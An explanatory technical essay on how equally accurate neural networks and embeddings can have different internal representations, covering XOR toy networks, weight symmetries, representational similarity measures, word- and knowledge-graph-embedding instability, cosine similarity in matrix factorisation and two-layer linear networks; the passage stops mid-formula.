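# Equal accuracy from different learned representations: what it means for interpreting neural embeddings

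## How two models can be equally accurate and different inside

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network multiplies an input by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple nonlinear rule, and repeats this over several layers until it produces an output, such as a label or the next word. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody specifies in advance what numbers should appear in the middle layers. Search engines compare these numbers to find similar documents, neuroscientists compare them with brain recordings, and interpretability researchers inspect them to learn how a model arrives at its answers.

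Two networks can score the same on a test with quite different middle layers, and one network's middle layers can change while its score stays the same. This matters because much of the work on interpreting neural embeddings assumes that the middle layers reflect what the network computes. How much it matters depends on what exactly is equal, what differs, and why. Two hidden neurons are enough to show most of the possibilities.

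### A network small enough to compute by hand

The task is XOR, short for "exclusive or". Given two numbers that are each 0 or 1, the network should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The hidden neurons use the ReLU rule, which lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = h₁ + h₂

The output always equals |x₁ − x₂|, and *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) gives the network in that form with its weight matrices. A textbook, *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023), points out that two ReLU neurons are the minimum for XOR and that this solution is one of infinitely many. Call it the difference network. Another solution, the counting network, is

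h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

Its first neuron counts the ones. Its second neuron becomes active only when there are two, and then cancels the count.

| Input | Correct output | Difference network (h₁, h₂) | Counting network (h₁, h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

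The pair (h₁, h₂) is the network's *representation* of an input, the pattern of internal activations the input produces. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the representation of a set of inputs as a matrix R with one row per input and one column per neuron. A row used as a vector to stand for a word, an image or a text is an *embedding*. A *feature* is a property of the input that some part of the representation tracks, and researchers often treat it as a direction in activation space. To look for a feature, they commonly train a *linear readout*, a weighted sum of activations meant to recover the property.

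In the difference network, the readout h₁ − h₂ recovers x₁ − x₂, which distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0). No readout can recover the number of ones from this network, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same representation. In the counting network, h₁ is the number of ones, but (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same representation. Someone who had seen only one of these networks might easily and wrongly conclude that XOR requires its features.

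### Three grades of sameness

An equal score is the weakest sense in which two models can be "equally good". Suppose two models each get nine items right on a ten-item test. They agree on every item if both give the same wrong answer to item 3, but they disagree on two items if one misses item 3 and the other misses item 7. Klabunde and colleagues give the general bounds. For error rates e₁ and e₂, the share of items on which the models disagree lies between |e₁ − e₂| and e₁ + e₂, capped at 1. For two models at 90% accuracy, that range is 0 to 20%.

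Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called the existence of many different but about equally accurate models the *Rashomon effect*, now its usual name, after the Japanese film in which witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictor variables out of thirty, and many of the resulting regressions will have nearly the lowest error. Breiman prints three such equations, within 1% of each other in error, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on three-dimensional data, starting from different random weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data. Breiman worried that if models fit equally well, their fit cannot be used to determine which variables matter. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon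 Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that where many models are equally good, the supposed trade-off between accuracy and simplicity disappears.

Present-day networks behave similarly. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices of a training run, such as starting weights and data order. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy stayed close to 86%, yet for up to about 50% of test images, at least two of the near-best models disagreed. On the easier Fashion-MNIST clothing images, the figure was typically under 20%. These figures are higher than they would be for a typical pair of models, because one differing model is enough to count an image. Two models that are each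 86% accurate can disagree on at most 28% of images.

Making the same prediction on every tested input is a stronger form of equivalence than equal accuracy. The difference and counting networks agree on all four XOR inputs, but on the input (½, ½) the difference network outputs 0 and the counting network outputs 1. The four inputs cover the whole XOR task, yet they don't determine what a network computes on other inputs. Off-distribution tests, which use inputs that differ systematically from the training data, can reveal such differences. A later section describes one of these tests on a hundred language models.

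In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several neural networks to imitate the same expert in a simulated environment. To compare the networks' behavior exhaustively, they used formal verification to construct every state that each network's choices could lead to, with all the transition probabilities. Some networks behaved identically throughout but differed in which input features ranked as most important. The rankings came from gradients, which measure how the output scores respond to small changes in the input. Two networks with the same scores for all possible inputs would have the same gradients, so these networks must have produced different scores for some inputs, even though they chose the same actions in every reachable state.

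Feature rankings are unreliable evidence that two models differ inside, though. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) looked at pairs of models with near-equal performance for which SHAP, a popular explanation method, ranked different features first. If the explanations were right, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. This was not the case for 76% of the pairs on a housing dataset and 66% on a wine dataset. The explanation method probably produced many of the apparent differences between models.

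The strongest form of behavioural equivalence is when two networks compute the same function, giving the same output for every possible input. No behavioural test can tell such networks apart, but their representations may still differ.

### Where the differences come from

One source of internal differences is *symmetry*, a change to the weights that alters the activations but not the outputs. Swapping the two neurons of the difference network, along with their weights, swaps the columns of R but leaves the sum h₁ + h₂ unchanged. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) shows that this works for any activation rule that acts on each neuron separately, because reordering the neurons before applying the rule gives the same result as reordering them afterwards. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

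ReLU neurons also allow rescaling. For any positive a, ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z). So one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a, divide its outgoing weights by a, and the factor cancels. With a = 10 for the first neuron, the difference network becomes

h₁ = ReLU(10x₁ − 10x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = h₁/10 + h₂

The representation of (1, 0) has moved from (1, 0) to (10, 0), but the function has not changed. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) states that each hidden neuron can be rescaled independently in this way, but that such rescaling fails for other common activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. Whether a ReLU network has further symmetries depends on its weights. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that, when no layer is narrower than the input, a sizeable region of weight settings has no symmetries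 beyond reordering and rescaling neurons.

*Redundancy*, the presence of the same task-relevant information in several parts of a representation, gives equally accurate models more ways to differ inside. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the ways spare neurons can change a representation without changing the function. A neuron's outgoing weight can be divided among several copies of it, a group of neurons can cancel one another out, or a neuron can have outgoing weights of zero. For example, if the two neurons of the counting network are added to the difference network with outgoing weights of zero, the enlarged network still computes |x₁ − x₂| for every input, but a linear readout can now recover the number of ones perfectly. A successful readout therefore shows that information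 is present in a layer, but not that the output depends on it.

Networks can also differ in which information they keep beyond what the task requires. The difference network discards the number of ones and the counting network discards which input is 1, but both can still compute XOR because it requires neither. Similarly, an image classifier may keep or discard information about a photograph's background without changing the labels it assigns.

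Finally, two networks may use different algorithms. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) discusses a variant of XOR by Jarvis and colleagues in which the two usual inputs are +1 or −1 and a third equals the correct label times a constant Δ. One solution depends on the third input alone and needs two effective hidden neurons. Another has four neurons, each tuned to one of the four input patterns. Training favours whichever solution the network learns faster, which is the four-neuron one when Δ is below √(2/3), about 0.82, and the other when Δ is above it. Both solutions fit the data, but unlike networks that differ only in the order of their neurons, they can give different outputs on new inputs. If the third input is set to zero, a network that depends on it alone gives the same output for everything, while the four-neuron network still gets the right answers.

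### Measuring how alike two representations are

Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for comparing representations, and four kinds come up repeatedly below. In the formulas, R and R′ are the two representation matrices for the same inputs, with each column shifted to have mean zero. The symbol ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* compares the k inputs closest to a given input in one representation with the k closest in the other. It is the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in at least one, averaged over all inputs.

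*Linear predictivity* is the share of variance in one representation, R′, that the best linear map W from the other, R, explains: R² = 1 − min ‖R′ − RW‖² / ‖R′‖². It is asymmetric, so predicting R′ from R may work better than the reverse.

A *similarity matrix* lists how similar a network's representations are for each pair of inputs, measured by inner product, correlation or distance. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, correlates the entries of two such matrices, so it can compare networks without matching their individual neurons.

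*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) also compares similarity matrices. In its linear form it equals ‖RᵀR′‖² / (‖RᵀR‖·‖R′ᵀR′‖) and runs from 0 to 1.

The table applies all four to the difference network, using distances for the neighbours (k = 1) and squared distances for RSA.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | Against the counting network | Against its own rescaled copy (a = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | reordering, rotation, uniform scaling | 0 | 1 |
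| Linear predictivity | any invertible linear change to the predicting side; rotation and uniform scaling of the predicted side | 0.09 (0.33 in reverse) | 1 |
| RSA | reordering, rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | −0.92 | 0.59 |
| CKA | reordering, rotation, uniform scaling, shifts | 0.04 | 0.75 |

All four measures distinguish between two networks that give identical answers on these inputs. But the changes a measure ignores are not the same as the changes that preserve a network's function. RSA and CKA give a lower similarity score even when a network is compared with a copy that computes the same function everywhere, because neither ignores the rescaling of a single neuron. The nearest-neighbour score is unaffected only because this example has so few points. All four measures also ignore rotations, which a ReLU layer generally cannot undergo because its activations are never negative.

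Researchers disagree about how much a similarity measure should ignore, and Klabunde and colleagues summarise the dispute. Raghu and colleagues argued that it should ignore every invertible linear change, since the next layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA for neural networks, objected that such a measure would count all full-rank representations as the same when there are more neurons than inputs.

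Networks that compute the same function can have very different similarity matrices. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR and found six distinct solutions in two families, and matrices from different families were nearly uncorrelated. By adding spare neurons, they also produced networks with exactly the same function whose matrices were nearly uncorrelated. They prove that the range of possible correlations with a reference matrix widens as neurons are added, up to limits that do not depend on the function. If there are few test inputs compared with the input's dimensions, as with a hundred photographs of many thousands of pixels, a network computing any given function can have a correlation arbitrarily close to +1 or −1 with any reference matrix, including one from brain recordings. For a hundred inputs, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough.

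Those networks were constructed, and training need not produce anything like them. Theiss and colleagues also show that requiring the smallest sum of squared weights would rule them out. Of all the weight settings related by these symmetries, those with the smallest sum share a single similarity matrix, under conditions that all six XOR solutions meet. In that matrix, each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. The matrix is then *identifiable*, meaning that the available evidence, here the function and the rule for choosing weights, determines it. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, pushes networks toward this minimum, but the proof covers only the exact minimum. A later section gives the full set of solutions for linear networks.

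### What similarity of one kind implies about the other

If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. Klabunde and colleagues describe this as the only reliable inference between representational similarity and output similarity. Networks with similar outputs can still have different representations, and they may agree on a test only because it was easy. Networks with a high representational similarity score can also give different outputs. For example, changing the difference network's output from h₁ + h₂ to h₁ − h₂ leaves every hidden activation the same, but the network no longer computes XOR.

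Almudévar and Ortega (2026) define "functional" differently in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, so their proof that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity does not contradict this. Klabunde and colleagues compare the outputs that networks give, whereas Almudévar and Ortega ask what an ideal readout could extract. In their definition, two representations Z₁ and Z₂ match on a task Y if neither adds any information about Y to the other, that is, if I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0. The h₁ − h₂ network passes that test because a new readout would restore XOR.

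On this definition, two representations that match on one task also match on any task whose answer can be computed from the first task's answer. For example, XOR is whether the number of ones is odd, so representations that match on the number of ones must also match on XOR. Matching on XOR does not guarantee matching on the number, because both hand-built networks determine the XOR answer but only the counting network determines the number. Reconstructing the input is the richest task, so representations that match on it also match on every task the input determines.

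Real readouts are not ideal, so Almudévar and Ortega restrict the definition to *usable information*, meaning what a chosen family of readouts can extract. How similar two representations look then depends on the family. They may look different if only rotations are allowed for mapping one onto the other, and nearly identical if any linear map is allowed.

Their experiments cover 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. They stitched each pair by training a small connecting layer that feeds one network's activations into the rest of the other network, then compared the resulting accuracy with the original. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, similarity on the broad groups was at least as high as similarity on the fine classes, apart from rare exceptions that they attributed to noise in training the connecting layers. Layers with nearly identical representations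 almost always stitched well, but so did many layers with dissimilar representations. How often dissimilar layers would stitch well in language models remains an open question, because the experiments include no language models and no transformers, the architecture behind most of them.

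## Word and item embeddings: similarities that training leaves open

In a word embedding, words used in similar ways have similar vectors, usually of a few hundred numbers each. Programs that classify text or find names in it take these vectors as input. Researchers also look up a word's nearest neighbours to learn how a newspaper or a parliament used it. Retraining the vectors on the same text with a different random seed changes many of those neighbours.

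### The same text with another seed

Word2vec learns word vectors from the words that appear near each other in text. Its skip-gram version gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is part of the surrounding context. The dot product of one word's middle vector and another word's context vector determines the predicted chance that the second word appears near the first. Training starts from random vectors, then raises the dot product for pairs that occur together in the text and lowers it for random pairs. GloVe, another common method, fits dot products to a table of how often words occur together.

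Most people find neighbours using *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, defined a word's stability as the percentage of its ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings share. Their example is the word "international" in three word2vec runs on New York Times arts coverage. The runs differed only in their random starting vectors.

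| Neighbours of "international" | Words |
|---|---|
| In all three runs | metropolitan, national |
| In runs 1 and 2 | rhode, society |
| In runs 1 and 3 | egyptian |
| In runs 2 and 3 | ballet, state, exhibitions |
| In run 1 only | debut, folk, reinstallation, chairwoman, philadelphia |
| In run 2 only | bard, chicago, whitney |
| In run 3 only | institute, glimmerglass, intensive, jazz |

The three pairs of runs share four, three and five of their ten words, so the stability is the average, 40%. The overlap score in the previous section divides by the number of distinct words in the two lists, so a pair that shares four words scores 25%. *Word Embeddings* (2020) notes that earlier studies used both versions and that either can be converted into the other.

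In their main study, Wendlandt and colleagues studied the 2,521 words that occur in all seven of their text collections: five sections of the New York Times, those sections combined, and the proceedings of the European Parliament. They trained embeddings of 50 to 800 dimensions with word2vec, GloVe and PPMI, an older method that compresses a table of word associations. Because PPMI involves no randomness, they repeated the training only for the other two, running each five times per setting. They then fitted a regression to predict a word's stability from properties of the word, the text and the algorithm.

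The regression explained about 30% of the variation. Word frequency alone explained less than 1%, so rarity is not the main problem. Even words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable. Numerals were the most stable part of speech, at 47% on average, and punctuation the least, at 22%, with nouns and verbs around 30%. These averages seem to include comparisons between different texts and algorithms, so they probably overstate the effect of the seed. Within a single kind of text, GloVe was the most stable method and word2vec was much less stable.

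In *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021) isolated the effect of the random seed by training each method five times on each of four collections of 41 to 49 million words. Even after 30 passes through the text, word2vec and GloVe had a stability below 60%, while fastText stayed near 90%. Stability rose with the number of dimensions up to about 300. More training made word2vec more stable, but GloVe became less stable after the fifth pass, so stopping training too early does not fully explain the instability. High stability also does not prove that a method is good. fastText builds a word's vector partly from its spelling, and a method that always listed similarly spelled words as neighbors would be perfectly stable.

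### When other models use the vectors

Changed neighbours would matter less if the models that use the vectors made the same predictions anyway. Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, tested this with two copies of Wikipedia, each containing about 4.5 billion words and downloaded about a year apart. They trained embeddings on both copies and rotated each pair into the best alignment. They then trained a separate model on each embedding, with the word vectors held fixed, and counted the test items on which the two models' predictions differed. The tasks included classifying sentences as positive or negative and labelling the names of people, places and organisations.

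The models disagreed on 3.6% to 25.9% of items, depending on the task, the method and the size of the vectors. Leszczynski and colleagues also found that adding 1% more text to the training data could change 15% of the predictions on a sentiment task. Accuracy can stay the same despite such changes, as in the ten-item test in the previous section.

Doubling the memory used for each word's vector, through more dimensions or more bits per number, lowered the disagreement by about 1.3 percentage points on average, until it levelled off at around 1,000 bits per word.

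Neighbour turnover was a good guide to which embeddings would produce disagreement, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 across vector sizes. A measure that directly compares the two tables of inner products between words did far worse, with correlations from −0.40 to 0.56. This comparison ranks settings, though, and most of the range comes from very small or heavily compressed vectors. It doesn't show that a change in a particular word's neighbours will cause a particular error.

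Wendlandt and colleagues studied individual words in a part-of-speech tagger. When the tagger could adjust the word vectors during its own training, it reached 95.5% accuracy and moved less stable words further from their starting vectors. With fixed vectors, accuracy fell to 85.0% and the link between a word's stability and the tagger's errors was clearer. So further training can compensate for some of the instability, but this doesn't help someone who reads neighbours directly from the original vectors.

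### Networks and knowledge graphs

In *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026) found the same pattern in embeddings of networks, where each vector stands for a node such as a scientific paper or a web page. They trained more than 150,000 embeddings with five methods. On seven real networks, they repeated each setting 30 times, with 4 to 4,096 dimensions, and trained a simple classifier on each embedding. At a given dimension, the classifiers' accuracy varied very little between runs, but their individual predictions changed.

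The predicted probabilities hardly differed between runs, even where the predicted classes did, because a very small shift can change the class of an item near the decision boundary. Such changes roughly cancel out in the accuracy. In many cases, stability and accuracy peaked at different embedding dimensions. For three of the methods, embeddings often kept becoming more stable after their accuracy had levelled off, so choosing the dimension by accuracy alone can leave avoidable instability.

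Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, report larger effects for knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (France, has capital, Paris). A model of such a graph learns a vector for each entity and proposes missing facts. The usual score, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranked list. Méroué and colleagues trained seven methods with five seeds each. On a graph of 14,541 entities, RotatE scored 0.288 with a standard deviation of 0.001. Yet two runs shared an average of 4.3 of their top ten answers to a question. For nearly a quarter of the questions, no answer appeared in the top ten of all five runs, and only 54 of 40,932 questions got the same ten answers from every run.

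The score does not reflect this because it depends only on the position of the known correct answer. The other nine answers can all change without affecting it, even though they are the candidates that someone using the model to discover new facts would check. Entity neighbours also changed between runs. With the DistMult method, an entity kept on average 5.6 of its ten neighbours.

Changing any one of the starting vectors, the order of the training data or the random negative examples had an effect of similar size, as did using a different graphics processor with every seed unchanged. The choice of method mattered more. TransE scored almost the same as DistMult on this graph but kept nearly eight of its top ten answers between runs.

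### Same predictions, different cosines

These experiments show that similarities change between runs but do not explain why. For *matrix factorisation*, a standard technique in recommender systems, there is a mathematical reason. The technique gives each user and each item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item by the dot product of the two. As with the rescaled ReLU neuron, one can multiply the first coordinate of every item by 2 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 2, which changes the angles between items but not the predictions. More generally, the predictions stay the same when one multiplies the item coordinates by any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal and the user coordinates by D⁻¹.

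Two items have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two users have embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first user's scores for the items are 4 and 2, and the second user's are 2 and 4. Every row of the table gives exactly these scores.

| Items' first coordinate | Item vectors | User vectors | Cosine between the items | Sum of all squared coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (3, 1), (3, −1) | 0 | 24 |
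| doubled | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (1.5, 1), (1.5, −1) | 0.6 | 16.5 |
| halved | (0.5, 1), (0.5, −1) | (6, 1), (6, −1) | −0.6 | 76.5 |
| multiplied by √3 | (√3, 1), (√3, −1) | (√3, 1), (√3, −1) | 0.5 | 16 |

The items are unrelated, similar or opposed depending on a factor that no prediction can reveal. Whether training settles on one of these rows depends on the penalty it uses to keep the model from fitting noise. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, compared two common choices. Let X be the table of which users consumed which items, B the matrix of item vectors, and XA the matrix of user vectors, so that the predictions are XABᵀ. The two training objectives are

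- product penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the product penalty, the objective depends on A and B only through ABᵀ, which D leaves unchanged, so all four rows of the table are equally good and the cosine is arbitrary. The separate penalties add up the squared coordinates of users and items, as in the table's last column. For these predictions the smallest possible sum is 16, so the √3 row is the best under this objective. Rotating users and items together leaves the sum unchanged, but it doesn't affect cosines.

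Steck and colleagues found that with the product penalty, if the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between every two different items exactly zero. Each item is then similar only to itself, although the model's recommendations stay the same. The table's top row is a small example of this. Avoiding the product penalty can make predictions worse, because earlier work that Steck and colleagues cite found that models trained with it predict held-out data better than models trained with the separate penalties.

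Even a unique cosine can be an artifact of the training settings. Suppose the data are the scores in the example, 4 and 2 for one user and 2 and 4 for the other. The solution that Steck and colleagues give for separate penalties then implies a cosine between the items of 2/(4 − λ), for penalty strength λ between 0 and 2. The cosine is close to 0.5 for a very weak penalty, 0.67 at λ = 1, and approaches 1 as λ approaches 2, while each user's ranking of the two items stays the same. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique solution gives the best similarities in practice.

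Steck and colleagues also ran a simulation with known clusters. They assigned 1,000 items to five clusters, generated the choices of 20,000 users with preferences among the clusters, and fitted 50-dimensional vectors. They plotted the item cosines as four heat maps, three for different scalings under the product penalty and one for the separate penalties. The clusters were much clearer in some maps than in others, although the three scalings make identical predictions and the researchers had avoided extreme ones. Because they chose those scalings by hand, the simulation shows what the objective permits but gives little evidence of how much two ordinary training runs would differ.

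One of their suggested remedies is to compare predictions rather than embeddings. The two users in the example have predicted scores (4, 2) and (2, 4), with a cosine of 0.8 in every row of the table. Comparing predictions removes the arbitrary scaling, but the cosine still depends on other choices. If one first subtracts each item's average score, the vectors become (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the cosine is −1. Both users like both items but prefer different ones, and subtracting the averages leaves only the difference in preference.

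### The same freedom in word vectors

Word vectors have even more of this freedom. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) shows that multiplying all the word vectors by any invertible matrix A, and all the context vectors by A⁻ᵀ (the transpose of its inverse), leaves the skip-gram model's fit to the text unchanged. For 300-dimensional vectors, A has 90,000 entries, which the text cannot determine. The hidden layers of linear networks, covered in the next section, allow the same kind of change. Fixing the context vectors of 300 words in advance removes the freedom and makes separate runs comparable, but the choice of those vectors is arbitrary, and a different choice would give different cosines.

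Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, make the same argument for GloVe and count how much of the freedom affects cosines. Rotations and uniform scaling leave cosines unchanged, so the remaining freedom has d(d + 1)/2 − 1 dimensions, or 45,149 for d = 300. They then measured the effect on a standard test that compares cosines with human similarity ratings for 353 pairs of words. By searching for a better scaling of the 300 coordinates in one set of word2vec vectors, they raised the rank correlation with the ratings from 0.700 to 0.797 without changing the model's predictions about the text. Since they tuned the scaling on the test itself, the gain would probably be smaller on new word pairs. Still, a difference of 0.1 between two embedding methods on this test may reflect scaling rather than what the methods have learned.

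Carrington and colleagues also tried a mathematically natural way to choose among the solutions. They required the matrix V of word vectors to satisfy VVᵀ = I, so that solutions can differ only by a rotation. The score of a set of GloVe vectors rose from 0.601 to 0.641, while that of the word2vec vectors fell from 0.700 to 0.645. So no single convention identifies the "real" similarities. But the trained vectors are not a random pick from the possible solutions. When the researchers scaled the GloVe coordinates at random 1,000 times, the original vectors scored near the upper end of the resulting range.

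It is therefore unclear how much of the change in neighbours between seeds comes from this freedom. A result from Schumacher and colleagues suggests that it isn't always the main cause. They included node2vec, which applies the skip-gram method to random walks through a network. At higher dimensions, rotating one node2vec run often aligned it almost perfectly with another, which would be impossible if the runs had stretched their coordinates very differently. Their neighbour lists still did not fully match. Small shifts in position are a likelier explanation there, because a tiny movement can swap a node's tenth and eleventh neighbours if they are almost equally close.

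### Does normalising the vectors solve the problem?

Bouhsine (2026) replies to Steck and colleagues in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepting their algebra but attributing the problem to the training objective rather than to cosine similarity. Bouhsine proposes requiring every item vector to have length 1 throughout training. Dividing vectors by their lengths afterwards doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions. If the length is fixed from the start, Bouhsine argues, any scaling D other than the identity would give at least one item vector a length other than 1, so training doesn't leave the scaling open. Many current methods already train this way, including CLIP, which learns matching vectors for images and captions.

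The proof has a gap. If D multiplies an item's squared coordinates bᵢ² by factors sᵢ, the item keeps its length when the sum of (sᵢ − 1)bᵢ² is zero. Positive and negative terms in this sum can cancel, but Bouhsine concludes that every coordinate with sᵢ ≠ 1 must be zero. For example, the items (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the squares of their first coordinates by 1.6 and those of their second coordinates by 0.4 keeps both lengths at 1, since (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1, but changes their cosine to 0.6.

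A third item at (1, 0) would prevent this, because its squared length would become 1.6. With many items in varied directions, unit length rules out every scaling of the coordinates, but it may not rule out the more general invertible changes. In k dimensions, these can alter lengths and angles in k(k + 1)/2 independent ways, and each item of length 1 removes at most one of them. The simulation by Steck and colleagues had 50 dimensions, which allows 1,275 ways, and only 1,000 items, so normalising just the items would leave at least 275. Normalising the 20,000 users as well would ordinarily remove these, and CLIP normalises both sides. A later section gives general conditions under which a model's predictions fix its embedding up to a linear transformation.

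Bouhsine's remedy therefore works for most models that normalise both sides and have plenty of data, even though the proof as written fails. However, a normalised model can no longer give a popular item high scores by making its vector long, so it may predict less well or differently. The remedy also doesn't help in the cases Steck and colleagues had in mind, where people train vectors with ordinary dot products and compute cosines afterwards. Bouhsine accepts that the problem remains in those cases, and in deep networks whose layers each have their own form of regularisation. Normalising also makes the cosine well defined but doesn't guarantee that it matches what people mean by similarity, or that training with another seed would produce the same neighbours.

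### What neighbour lists can support

A neighbour list from one embedding is weak evidence about any particular word on it. Only one of the three runs placed "glimmerglass" near "international", so that result is little evidence about arts journalism. All three lists better fit the broader claim that the neighbours of "international" in this text include many words from the names of arts institutions.

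Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, found that including or leaving out specific documents can also change similarities substantially, especially in small collections. They recommend never relying on a single embedding, and instead training many, each on a random sample of documents drawn with replacement from the collection. The average similarity of two words across these embeddings is more reliable than the similarity in any one of them, and the spread indicates how reliable the average is. The method suits comparative claims particularly well. If one word is closer than another to "international" in 48 of 50 embeddings, that order is unlikely to be due to the random seed or a few documents.

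Combining runs reduces the instability but may not remove it. Méroué and colleagues put knowledge-graph models in groups of five and combined each group's answers to each question by voting. The combined answers still differed between groups, but less than answers differed between single models.

Retraining also cannot detect an arbitrary choice that every run shares. In the worked example with separate penalties, the two items have a cosine of 0.67 in every run when λ = 1, and near 0.5 in every run when the penalty is much weaker. To attribute a similarity to the text or to the users' behaviour, one also has to check that it persists when the penalty, the number of dimensions and preferably the training method are varied.

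## Two-layer linear networks: every equally good solution written down

Like word vectors, the hidden-layer representations of a linear network can be freely transformed by any invertible matrix. A linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear function such as ReLU in between, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. Theorists study these networks because they learn in some of the same ways as nonlinear ones but can be analyzed exactly. For example, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derives the long plateaus and sudden drops in error that also occur when nonlinear networks train.

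*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives a formula for every setting of the weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. These settings form the *solution manifold*. The formula lets us work out which properties of the hidden layer all these solutions share and which vary.

### Same outputs, different item vectors

The network turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x and then into an output y = W₂h = W₂W₁x. Let Q be any invertible matrix with one row and one column per hidden neuron. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, the output is still W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x, but the hidden vector becomes Qh.

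Suppose there are two items, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network has to reproduce its input. With two hidden neurons, W₁ = Q and W₂ = Q⁻¹ solve this task for every invertible Q, and the items' hidden vectors are the columns of Q.

| | Orthogonal network | Sheared network |
|---|---|---|
| Q, row by row | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, 1], [0, 1]] |
| Q⁻¹, row by row | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, −1], [0, 1]] |
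| Hidden vectors of the items | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Cosine between them | 0 | 0.71 |
| Outputs | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Sum of all squared weights | 4 | 6 |

In the sheared network, the second item activates both neurons, and the readout removes the overlap by subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's. A researcher looking only at the hidden layer would probably conclude that this network represents the two items as related. Other choices of Q can produce any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

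### Inputs that the task does not need

Equally good solutions can also differ in ways that Q does not capture, because the task may not need everything in the input. Suppose the inputs have three coordinates, the target is the first coordinate, and the training items are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Braun and colleagues divide the input space into three parts. In this example, the first coordinate is *relevant*, because the best linear prediction of the target uses it. The second is *irrelevant*, because it varies in the training data but contributes nothing to that prediction. The third is *unobserved*, because it is zero in every training item.

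The hidden layer can carry irrelevant information at any strength if the readout ignores it or cancels it out. With h = (x₁, 5x₂) and an output equal to the first neuron, the three items have hidden vectors (1, 0), (1, 5) and (0, 5). The cosine is 0.20 between the first two items, which should produce the same output, and 0.98 between the last two, which should produce different outputs.

For the general formula, let USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the best linear map from inputs to targets. The columns of V are the relevant input directions, the columns of U are the output directions they affect, and the diagonal matrix S holds the strength of each connection. For any training input x, the hidden vector in every optimal solution has the form

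h = Q√S Vᵀx + Γ₁Pᵢx

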